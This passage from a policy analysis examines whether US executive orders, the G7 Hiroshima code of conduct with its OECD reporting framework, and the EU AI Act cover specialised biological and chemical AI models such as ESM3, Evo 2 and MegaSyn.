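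Commerce's promise of a biological survey slightly supports the substitute reading. If the department had thought that reporting could apply only to models meeting all five conditions, it would have had few or no biological models to survey. It is unclear whether Commerce ever sent the survey. The department had to keep companies' answers confidential, so outsiders could not see which developers reported or how they interpreted the order.

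Two technical points in the draft would have helped with specialised models. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as does the formula used here to estimate training computation. It also defined a company broadly enough to include universities and research centres. The order's duty to report models applied to "companies", whereas its duty to report large computing clusters also covered "individuals, or other organizations or entities", so a university or non-profit could have argued that it did not have to report its models. That mattered for biology, where academic groups build many of the tools.

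Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and noted that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". It deferred the lower threshold for biological models, although at least one known model already exceeded it. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, launched three months earlier, was ten times over that threshold.

In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's centre for testing advanced models, asked the public for information on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. The request covered these specialised models whether or not they were also general-purpose, and it included chemical models, which had no threshold of their own in the executive order. It invited comments but did not require developers to do anything.

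### What the thresholds missed

A chemical model such as MegaSyn is not trained on biological sequences, so only the 10^26 threshold applied, and no such model is likely to come anywhere near it. The list of red-team results that companies had to report in the meantime also omits chemical weapons, although it mentions biological ones.

Small biological models such as RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 also fell below the reporting threshold. A fixed threshold exempts small models whether or not they are dangerous. The smaller Evo 2 was only 6% below it, so a developer who wanted to avoid reporting could have stopped training slightly early.

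The 10^23 threshold also left a gap for general models with extra training in biology. It did not apply if most of a model's data were ordinary text, even if the developer had added a large collection of DNA or protein sequences.

Section 4.2(c) separately required Commerce to propose regulations for cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power. American providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The interim test was training with more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster. There was no lower threshold for biology because the legal basis was a national emergency over cyberattacks. The planned rule would therefore not have covered a foreign group that rented American computers to train a protein model the size of ESM3.

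The duty to report computing clusters would not have revealed such a project either, because it applied only to clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Completing 10^24 operations in 30 days, with chips running at 40% of their rated speed, requires a cluster rated at about 10^18 operations per second, a hundredth of the reporting threshold.

### Section 4.4 and biological risk

The order's most useful provisions on specialised biological models are in Section 4.4, which is not limited by the definition. The section addresses the misuse of AI to develop or use CBRN weapons, especially biological ones. It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess which types of AI model might present CBRN risks and to recommend how the government should regulate or oversee them. It also required the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences,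 Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on science. The study had to cover the risks from "generative AI models trained on biological data", a description that fits ESM3 and Evo 2 whether or not they count as broad. The National Academies described the study's subject as "AI-enabled biological design tools" and the data used to train them.

Homeland Security completed its report in April 2024 and warned that AI could lower the barriers to CBRN attacks for people at every skill level. It also warned that weaknesses in existing biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely.

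The National Academies study focused much more closely on specialised tools. It concluded that existing tools could design toxins and other simple biological molecules, and that some of those designs might get past DNA suppliers' checks on orders. The harm would probably be local, because a toxin does not spread from person to person. Tools might be able to model particular features linked to virulence, but changing a pathogen to make it more dangerous was much harder, partly because researchers lacked suitable data. The study found no tool that could design a new virus from scratch.

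That last finding is already out of date. In September 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that it had used Evo models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked in the laboratory. The result shows that AI models can generate whole viral genomes, but not that anyone can design a human pandemic virus, because these viruses have small genomes and do not infect people.

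The National Academies also emphasised that a digital design must still be physically made and tested, and that AI does not necessarily make that work easier. But they acknowledged a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of these tools, so the study's conclusions are better read as expert judgement than as measurements.

The study recommended an "if-then" strategy instead of fixed restrictions. For example, if researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and the severity of an infection, the government should test whether models can predict or design virulence. If a model can reliably generate a new virus that reproduces, the government should assess whether the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. According to the study, new data is the best early sign of new abilities, because AlphaFold 2 was possible only after scientists had built a large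 public collection of protein structures.

The if-then strategy is quite different from a computation threshold. A small model trained on unusually revealing data about human viruses would attract attention under the strategy even though its training could fall far below 10^23 operations, while a huge model trained on harmless sequences might exceed the threshold but raise little concern. The strategy is harder to apply because someone has to keep track of new datasets and decide which ones matter, whereas a developer can calculate training computation in a few minutes. The National Academies left that tracking to the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. The study also recommended that federal agencies fund the development of advanced biological AI tools, so it was not arguing for slowing the field.

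The other half of section 4.4 deals with synthetic DNA. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist suppliers, and the executive order directed the White House's science office to create a framework encouraging those suppliers to screen sequences and customers. Federal agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Homeland Security was to develop a way to test how well the screening worked.

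Screening does not require defining which AI models to cover, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the design came from Evo 2, a small unpublished model or a human expert. But screening does nothing about chemical weapons, and the federal purchasing rule would not cover buyers without federal funding. Screening also works less well against sequences that do not resemble known threats, such as the toxin designs described by the National Academies.

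Two other provisions could have helped with specialised models. Section 4.1(b) told the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether AI could produce outputs that represent biological, chemical or nuclear threats, and did not limit this to dual-use foundation models. Section 4.7 told agencies to review federal data that might contribute to CBRN weapons, including how people could use the data to train AI. The National Academies later placed a similar emphasis on data.

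### Revocation and Executive Order 14409

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in an order that cancelled many of his predecessor's policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reporting thresholds had existed for less than 15 months, and Commerce had not finalised its proposed rule. Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, and its largest version had used more than 22 times the computation that would have triggered a biological report. The National Academies study also came out after the revocation. Its news release, Fuller's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (2025), is dated mid-March.

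The next federal system for selecting advanced models came in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order defines "covered frontier models" by their ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using classified tests. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

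Unlike the 2023 order, the 2026 order does not explicitly require broad training data, a minimum number of parameters or a wide range of uses. A specialised system for finding and exploiting software flaws could therefore qualify if it performed well enough, although it would probably have failed the 2023 definition. The 2023 order covered several hazards, but the 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities, so a protein design model would not qualify, however dangerous it was.

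The meaning of "covered frontier model" remained unclear after the order appeared. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and seems to leave the definition to the classified process. The White House finished the accompanying framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the threshold is classified and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

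Officials described the framework to companies on 4 August, and some details leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a model is covered if it is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" abilities and poses a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

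"National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the reported definition may be wider than the order. But Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe a framework for vetting cybersecurity risks that would focus on the top models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their sources confirmed that the framework exempted models with public weights, which would exclude Evo 2 and the open ESM3 even if the government considered biological risk. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they might later include open models.

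In September, Axios reported that sources still considered the definition an open question. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. Developers therefore have no public definition to check a specialised model against, apart from the order's own reference to cyber capabilities.

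Federal policy on biological risk has continued separately, mostly through the approach in section 4.4. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes two new policies. One, from July 2026, restricts high-risk life-sciences research, including plans to make certain dangerous biological agents designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, such as building a design tool, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

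The other is a national policy on DNA synthesis screening, which the White House released on 5 November 2026. It requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and the sequences they order. The policy applies to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to developers of biological design tools.

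## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 published its code of conduct on 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed the executive order. The code is voluntary, and its scope is much looser than the order's, with no threshold for size or training computation. It could cover a leading protein-design model, but there is little sign that any developer has applied it to one.

### From Hiroshima to the December framework

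In May 2023, when Japan chaired the G7, leaders meeting in Hiroshima told their ministers to set up a process for discussing generative AI by the end of the year. A presentation by Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI, 2025) lists the topics they suggested, which included governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, but not weapons. The G7 consists of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and the European Union also takes part. The governments behind the other four instruments therefore all took part in this one.

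On 7 September the G7 digital and technology ministers (2023) issued ten draft principles. In the first, they asked developers to take safety measures and consider societal risks before deployment, without naming any particular danger. The ministers were working from a report on generative AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The main concerns in that report included disinformation, privacy, fairness, and security and safety.

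On 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed two finished documents, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. They share the same 11 headings and almost the same scope provision, but the code has more practical detail, including a hazard list that the principles lack. Both call for transparency reports on significant new releases, but only the code sets out what the reports should contain, such as safety evaluations and red-teaming results.

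The principles are for organisations that develop or use advanced systems, while the code is for developers. In a statement on 1 December 2023, G7 ministers extended the principles to everyone involved with advanced AI, including users of open-source systems, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use and digital literacy. If ESM3 counts as advanced, a laboratory that downloads the open version would therefore come under the principles, but it would come under the code only if it also develops advanced systems.

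### "The most advanced AI systems"

The code offers guidance to organisations that work on "the most advanced AI systems", including "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". It then drops "most" and refers to "advanced AI systems". The G7 did not define "advanced", list any models or appoint anyone to decide which systems qualify, so in practice each organisation decides for itself.

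A leading protein-design system arguably qualifies. "Including" normally introduces examples, so other kinds of AI system can count if they are advanced enough. Crouse (2023), in *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, also read the code as focusing on foundation models and generative AI without being limited to them. If "most advanced" means most advanced at a given task, the best protein-design system qualifies, and AlphaFold 2 qualified in 2023 as a predictor of protein structures, even though it is not generative. ESM3 is a generative AI system, so the case for covering it does not depend on how "including" is read.

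"Most advanced" could also be read to exclude specialised systems. If the phrase ranks all AI systems together, a model that handles only proteins would come well below a leading language model. The examples in the scope phrase may also indicate the sort of system the G7 meant. Some of the code's measures, such as watermarking and telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, fit chatbots and image generators much better than scientific tools. This is not decisive, since the code asks for these measures only where they are appropriate or technically feasible.

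The drafting record shows that the G7 had foundation models and generative AI in mind, but it doesn't settle whether the code also covers specialised hazardous systems. In September the ministers referred to "advanced AI systems in particular foundation models and generative AI", and elsewhere used "such as" to introduce the same two categories. The leaders again used "in particular" in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), which accompanied the code. Neither statement mentions biological or chemical models, but "in particular" implies that the wider category has other members.

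The September statement did not include the word "most", and adding it narrowed the scope. A good protein model that was not among the best might have counted as advanced in September but would be unlikely to qualify under the final text. The final wording could cover a leading specialised system, especially a generative one, but the G7 probably did not have such systems in mind.

The code does not require a system to outperform everything already released, as the July White House commitments did, or to have tens of billions of parameters, as the executive order did. But it applies only to the most advanced systems, so a system can lose coverage when a better one appears, even if it is as capable as before. AlphaFold 2, for example, stopped being Google DeepMind's most advanced structure predictor when the company announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. MegaSyn could propose nerve agents whether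 or not it was among the leading molecule generators, but it would qualify only if it was.

### The hazard list in action 1

Under the first of the code's 11 actions, organisations should test advanced systems and reduce the risks they find. The G7 made several additions to the hazard list, but it otherwise closely follows the one in the White House commitments, including a reminder that cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence.

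| Hazard in the code | In the White House list? | What the G7 added |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes, except nuclear | Nuclear risks and a mention of non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Nothing substantial |
| Health and safety, including tool use and control of physical systems | Partly | Health and safety in general, and interference with critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Yes | Models that train other models |
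| Societal risks, such as bias | Yes | Breaches of the law, including on privacy |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights | Not as a separate item | A separate item that covers disinformation |
| Chain reactions | No | Events whose effects could spread through a city, a field of activity or a community |

The CBRN item fits biological design tools somewhat better than the equivalent example in the executive order, which was about helping non-experts. It covers lower barriers to weapons development "including for non-state actors", so it also applies to help for state weapons programmes. The item on chain reactions could describe an epidemic, but the G7 gave no examples.

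The code calls for attention to these hazards only "as appropriate", weaker than the "significant attention" that companies promised the White House. But it also calls for testing at several points in a system's life, not just for major public releases. If MegaSyn counted as an advanced system, its owner would have reason to test it for chemical weapons risks even while keeping it in-house.

The code also warns organisations generally not to develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety. But the warning and the testing apply only to "advanced AI systems", so neither covers a specialised system that falls outside that term. The code does not rule out publishing model weights, even for systems it covers. The sixth action calls on developers to store weights securely to prevent "unsanctioned release", which would not stop a developer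 from deliberately releasing a model like Evo 2.

### Academic and public developers

The code is open to organisations "from academia, civil society, the private sector, and/or the public sector". Academic and non-profit developers of biological tools, such as Stanford University and the Arc Institute, were therefore among the types of organisation that could endorse it.

### The OECD reporting framework

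The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring how organisations applied it, and ministers gave the OECD this task in March 2024. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's timeline, *Hiroshima AI Process*, 20 organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer. The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible and has answered every question, but do not verify the substance of the answers.

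The reporting framework defines advanced AI systems far more broadly than the code seems to. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD defines them as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or content. This definition describes AI in general, so MegaSyn, AlphaFold 2, ESM3 and Evo 2 would all qualify, whether or not they were the best in their fields. However, the definition governs who can take part in the reporting, and the G7 has not written it into the code.

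The range of participants reflects this breadth. The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon all submitted reports, as did Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea also submitted one, though it is probably not a developer of the most advanced AI systems. The OECD (2025) said the participants included research and educational institutions, but no university appears on the list.

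On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework, meant to attract smaller organisations and those that use AI rather than develop it. Another 35 reports appeared between 2 October and 19 November 2026. Sixteen came from organisations that had filed in 2025, including what appears to be a second report from Google. The 19 newcomers include Cohere, which develops language models, and RATP, the Paris public transport operator. None of the newcomers is known mainly for biological or chemical design models. EvolutionaryScale, the Arc Institute and Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the developers most closely associated with ESM3, Evo 2 and MegaSyn, have never filed a report.

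### Specialised models in the reports

At least three filers had developed specialised scientific models. Google's case is the most revealing because the company already had relevant material for a report under the code. Google DeepMind had assessed the biological risks of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules and how they interact. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) describes that assessment and a planned trial of biosecurity screening for the AlphaFold Server, the online service through which scientists use the model.

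Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) discusses AlphaFold only in its final section, on the benefits of AI, where Google mentions drug discovery, the Nobel Prize and free access for scientists. The sections on risk are mainly about frontier models, foundation models and the applications built on them. The risks Google names for model testing are self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, child safety and persuasion. Biological weapons are not among them, although they are in the first item on the code's hazard list.

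Google treated AlphaFold 3 as a benefit to report under action 9, on global challenges, and not as a system whose risks it should report, even though the model was a well-known specialised one and Google had a separate biosecurity assessment to describe. That assessment is much the kind of work that action 1 calls for, so the omission does not show that Google neglected the model's risks. It also does not show that Google considered the model outside the code.

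The Japanese company Preferred Networks develops both a language model, PLaMo, and Matlantis, which simulates materials and molecules at the atomic level, according to its company profile. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names PLaMo but not Matlantis, and the red-teaming the company was considering was for language model products. This is weaker evidence than Google's report because a general atomic simulator is not obviously hazardous. Fujitsu, which filed in both years, had also worked on a biological model. Three weeks before the G7 published the code, Fujitsu (2023) announced generative AI for drug discovery, developed with the Japanese research institute RIKEN, that predicts how a protein's structure changes.

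The questionnaire's design partly explains why specialised models get so little attention. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, in the version used in 2025, does not ask organisations to list the models their answers cover, and no question mentions CBRN risks. A company with a protein model could answer every question without considering whether the code applied to that model. Bogen and colleagues found that of the first 24 reports, 13 described company-wide practices, ten also gave information about particular models, and only one focused mainly on specific models.

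The second version, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, is more specific about hazards. Organisations can tick a box to say they set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, above which extra safeguards apply. The questions on risk single out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and act with some independence), but not biological or chemical models. A developer of a protein model could still take part, because the form defines model developers as organisations that design, build and train AI models.

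More specialised organisations may yet report. When the OECD (2026) launched the new version, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Qubit Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, and CEA, a French public research organisation. Neither had a report on the OECD's list by the end of November 2026.

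## The EU AI Act negotiations on general-purpose models

Unlike the G7 code, the EU AI Act is binding law, so its drafters could not leave each developer to decide whether it applied. They argued for a year over how to define the large models behind chatbots. They settled on the category "general-purpose AI model", which is based on how many different things a model can do rather than how dangerous it is. It is still disputed whether this includes a protein model such as ESM3. There is a real argument for coverage in the Act's text, but the European Commission's guidelines suggest that such a model is not covered.

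### The Council and Parliament drafts

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no category for general models. It sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, so systems with no particular purpose were hard to classify. In the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the "general purpose AI system", meaning a system that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions. A provider is whoever develops an AI product and puts it on the market. Examples of these functions included speech recognition, translation, question answering and pattern detection.

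A protein-design model would probably not have qualified as a general-purpose system, because its provider intends it for one branch of science. Qualifying would have made little difference, because the Council attached duties only to general-purpose systems that people might use for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, which did not include biological design.

Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 (European Parliament, *Texts adopted*, 2023) would instead have regulated the underlying model as well as the finished system. It defined a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The model's provider would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not anyone used the model for a high-risk purpose.

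Those duties would have suited a biological design tool, since its misuse is a foreseeable risk to health. The obstacle was the definition, which required a model to be designed for generality of output. ESM3 is adaptable, but it is hard to argue that a model designed to produce proteins meets that requirement.

### Recital 60g and interpretability

Parliament also explained in recital 60g why it was excluding pre-trained models that were built for a more limited set of applications and could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and give the reasons for them. Parliament cited these models' "greater interpretability", which was supposed to make their behaviour less unpredictable.

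Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand why a model produces a particular output. Some narrow models are easy to interpret because they are small and simple, but handling only proteins does not in itself make a model easier to understand. The largest ESM3 protein model is the size of a large language model and works in much the same way. Brixi and colleagues had to train a second model on Evo 2's internal activity to find out what Evo 2 had learned. Biological models are harder to interpret than chatbots in one respect, because anyone can read a chatbot's answer and form a view of it, but even an expert usually cannot tell what a new protein will do without further software or a laboratory test.

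The second half of the reason is better, because a model that produces only proteins will not unexpectedly write malicious code or manipulate a user, so a regulator knows roughly which dangers to look for. That could justify requiring fewer tests for narrow models, but it is a weak reason for requiring none.

Predictability also has little to do with misuse. It reduces the risk that a model will surprise its user, but someone designing a toxin wants a tool that behaves as expected. The results of the MegaSyn experiment were alarming because the software did what the researchers asked. A month after Parliament's vote, Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI on somewhat similar grounds, but they also called for other laws to cover those models. Recital 60g contained no such proposal.

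Recital 60g would have excluded only those specialised models that "cannot be adapted" to a wide range of tasks, and it gave simple multi-purpose systems as the example. A large protein model could have fallen outside both this exclusion and the definition of a foundation model. The recital is not in the final Act, so it has no legal force. It is useful mainly as evidence that Parliament considered narrower models and deliberately left them out.

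### Tiers, objections and the December deal

In October 2023 Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed a tiered plan. All foundation models would have some transparency duties. The most capable ones, whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not be fully understood, would have stricter duties such as outside testing. General-purpose systems with very many users would form another tier. Negotiators broadly supported the plan at their 24 October meeting but had not settled how to measure capability.

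In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models, fearing that they would hold back European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. In a joint paper, they argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. They proposed that foundation model developers follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no penalties at first.

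The dispute was about language models, and neither side appears to have had protein design in mind. But the three governments' plan would have covered specialised hazardous systems even less, because a rule that applies only to listed applications doesn't cover a dangerous model whose application isn't listed.

By the final round of talks, the drafters had combined the tiers with the Council's older term. The 6 December version of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) defines a "general-purpose AI model" in almost the same words as the final Act. It also includes the stricter tier for models with "systemic risk" and a threshold of 10^25 operations. Negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December after three days of talks and announced it around midnight.

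Lawyers and officials then finished the text. According to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Its formal name is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

Two small changes between the December draft and the published text strengthen the case that the Act covers specialised models. One is in recital 98. The December draft suggested that self-supervised models with at least a billion parameters "can display" significant generality, while the published text states that they "should be considered to display" it, which comes close to a presumption.

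The definition of systemic risk also changed. The draft required both a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach and foreseeable harm to public health, safety or other interests. The final text requires only one of these. A biological design tool may have only a few thousand users, so the draft's requirement of wide reach could have excluded it however harmful it was.

### The agreed definition

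Under Article 3(63) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a general-purpose AI model must meet three conditions:

- It displays "significant generality".
- It can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.
- Developers can integrate it into a variety of other systems or applications.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data but does not require it. It applies regardless of how the provider releases the model. Models used only for research, development or prototyping are outside the definition until they reach the market.

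Unlike the definition in the US executive order, the Act's definition has no condition about danger, and the article itself sets no minimum size. The definition therefore depends almost entirely on generality, which the Act does not define. Adding either "across several domains" or "including within one domain" would have settled most of the argument about biological models.

Recitals 98 and 99 help somewhat, but in opposite directions. Recital 98, the one about a billion parameters, treats parameter count as one possible measure of generality. It covers both of the difficult conditions, since the models it describes should be considered to display generality and to perform a wide range of tasks. Recital 99 calls large generative models a typical example of a general-purpose model, because they can flexibly generate content "such as in the form of text, audio, images or video". That list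 omits proteins and DNA, but "typical" and "such as" leave room for other cases.

All providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. None of the four duties requires a developer to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so the developer of a protein model that counted as general-purpose but did not have systemic risk would mainly have more paperwork.

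### Systemic risk and the 10^25 presumption

The duties relevant to misuse apply to the higher tier, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate and adversarially test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Recital 110 lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified, in wording that closely follows the G7 code. They include lower barriers to CBRN weapons and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

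Like the other hazard lists of 2023, this one does not widen the scope to more models, even though a biological design tool might fit its first items better than a chatbot does.

A model enters the higher tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The largest ESM3 used about 11% of that amount, and the largest Evo 2 used 22.5%. Meta's Llama 3.1 used well over the threshold. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

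The Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models in the higher tier, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include parameters, data, training computation, benchmark results and number of users.

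One of the criteria requires the Commission to consider a model's types of input and output, "e.g. biological sequences". The phrase was already in the December draft, which came five weeks after the US executive order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequence data. The order may have prompted the phrase, though nothing in the draft confirms this.

The phrase suggests that the drafters thought a model working with DNA or proteins could be general-purpose, because Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the phrase also fits a language model that can read and write DNA sequences as well as text, which would be general-purpose on any view. The drafters may have meant only that biological ability makes a general model more worrying.

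The same criterion refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", meaning each type of data, such as text or images. If the comparison with the most advanced models always meant comparison with the best chatbot at everything, no protein model could have high-impact capabilities. Comparison by modality would let the Commission judge ESM3 against other models that generate proteins. The July White House commitments may also have allowed this, but that was uncertain.

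However, the Commission can place only general-purpose AI models in the higher tier. It cannot designate a single-purpose model, even one that is extremely dangerous and took 10^26 operations to train.

### The high-risk list and the research exemption

The Act also regulates "high-risk" AI systems, but software that can design toxins is almost certainly not one of them. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, and both depend on what the provider intends the system to do.

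One route to high-risk status is through product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product listed in Annex I that needs an outside safety assessment. The list includes lifts, toys and medical devices, but not medicines. Software that diagnoses a patient may be a medical device, but software that proposes a molecule for chemists to study normally is not.

The other way a system can count as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. None of these areas includes designing proteins, chemicals or pathogens. The Commission can add new uses to the annex, but only within the existing areas, so covering biological design would require new legislation.

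Even an item on weapons in the high-risk list might have done little to cover MegaSyn, because its owner intended it to find medicines and high-risk status generally follows intended purpose. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but providers must take it into account only once a system is classed as high-risk. A separate list of prohibited practices covers practices such as manipulation and social scoring, and does not mention weapons either.

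The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a state weapons programme.

Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts AI built and released "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Biological design tools are scientific instruments, so at first sight the exemption could cover nearly all of them.

The word "sole" narrows the exemption for scientific research. Recital 25 adds that any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act, so having scientists as customers does not exempt a model. Melissa Hopkins, who advises on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (2025) that the exemption covers only models developed solely for scientific research and not for commercial applications. Hopkins places the largest ESM3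 model outside the exemption because it is commercially available in the EU.

That seems right for a model that a company sells access to. A provider might reply that drug discovery is itself research and development, and that every paying customer uses the model for it, but accepting that argument would leave little for recital 25 to preserve.

Evo 2 has a stronger claim to the exemption, since a non-profit institute and universities led the work and released the model for free. The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models also apply only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include free supply. It is unclear how either test would apply to a project that included Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in people using such models. The answer depends on the developers' purposes, regardless of what others could do with the model.

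The general-purpose rules apply only once a model reaches the market, so they would not cover a molecule generator that a company keeps in-house and uses only for research.

### Is ESM3 a general-purpose AI model?

ESM3 is the best test of the definition because it does several tasks within one field. It can generate a new protein, predict a protein's structure and function, and find a sequence that would fold into a given structure. People disagree about whether it meets the first two conditions in Article 3(63), but nobody seriously disputes the third, since other software can use its outputs for screening or design.

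Recital 98 provides the simplest argument that the Act covers ESM3. Even the open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, and its developers trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. On a literal reading of the recital, every version should be considered general and competent at a wide range of tasks. A European Commission question-and-answer page quotes the recital as clarifying which models "should be deemed" to meet those conditions.

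The literal reading has two weaknesses. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so a billion-parameter model that clearly did only one thing would still fall outside the definition in Article 3(63). The recital would also cover some models that hardly anyone would call general, such as a large self-supervised weather model. The recital is better read as a presumption that a provider can rebut. Even on that reading, ESM3's provider would have to explain why the model is too narrow to meet the definition.

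The Commission's guidelines reverse that starting point. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the Commission adopted them on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply. Under their "indicative criterion", a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or generate images or video from text.

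The figure is the same as the biological threshold in the US executive order, but in the European criterion it is a minimum for all models. The second part of the criterion then excludes most biological models.

The guidelines, published by the European Commission (2025), have an annex on the training computation of models with about one billion parameters, which suggests that the Commission meant 10^23 as a substitute for the figure in recital 98. For specialised models it is a poor substitute. A model with exactly one billion parameters reaches the threshold only after processing about 17 trillion tokens:

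10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

By the same formula, the open ESM3 model processed roughly 320 billion tokens. Few biological models of that size would come close to 17 trillion tokens. The smaller version of Evo 2 has 6.5 times the number of parameters given in recital 98, yet its training used just under 10^23 operations.

| Test | ESM3, open | ESM3, largest |
|---|---|---|
| At least one billion parameters (recital 98) | yes, 1.4 billion | yes, 98.5 billion |
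| Self-supervised, with a large amount of data (recital 98) | yes | yes |
| More than 10^23 operations (guidelines) | no, 2.7% of the figure | yes, 10.7 times the figure |
| Generates language, or images or video from text (guidelines) | no, on the ordinary meaning | no, on the ordinary meaning |
| More than 10^25 operations (systemic risk) | no, 0.03% of the figure | no, 10.7% of the figure |

The guidelines are not binding. As Qureshi and colleagues point out, the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively and that each model needs a case-by-case assessment. But the Commission also enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, so a provider that concludes from the guidelines that ESM3 is not covered has little reason to expect enforcement action.

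Whether ESM3 is a general-purpose AI model depends on whether the Act or the Commission's published interpretation of it carries more weight. Either view is defensible under the Act alone, and recital 98 makes coverage a serious possibility. ESM3 probably does not qualify under the Commission's interpretation, and the open version is further from qualifying than the largest one.

### Hopkins's two routes to coverage

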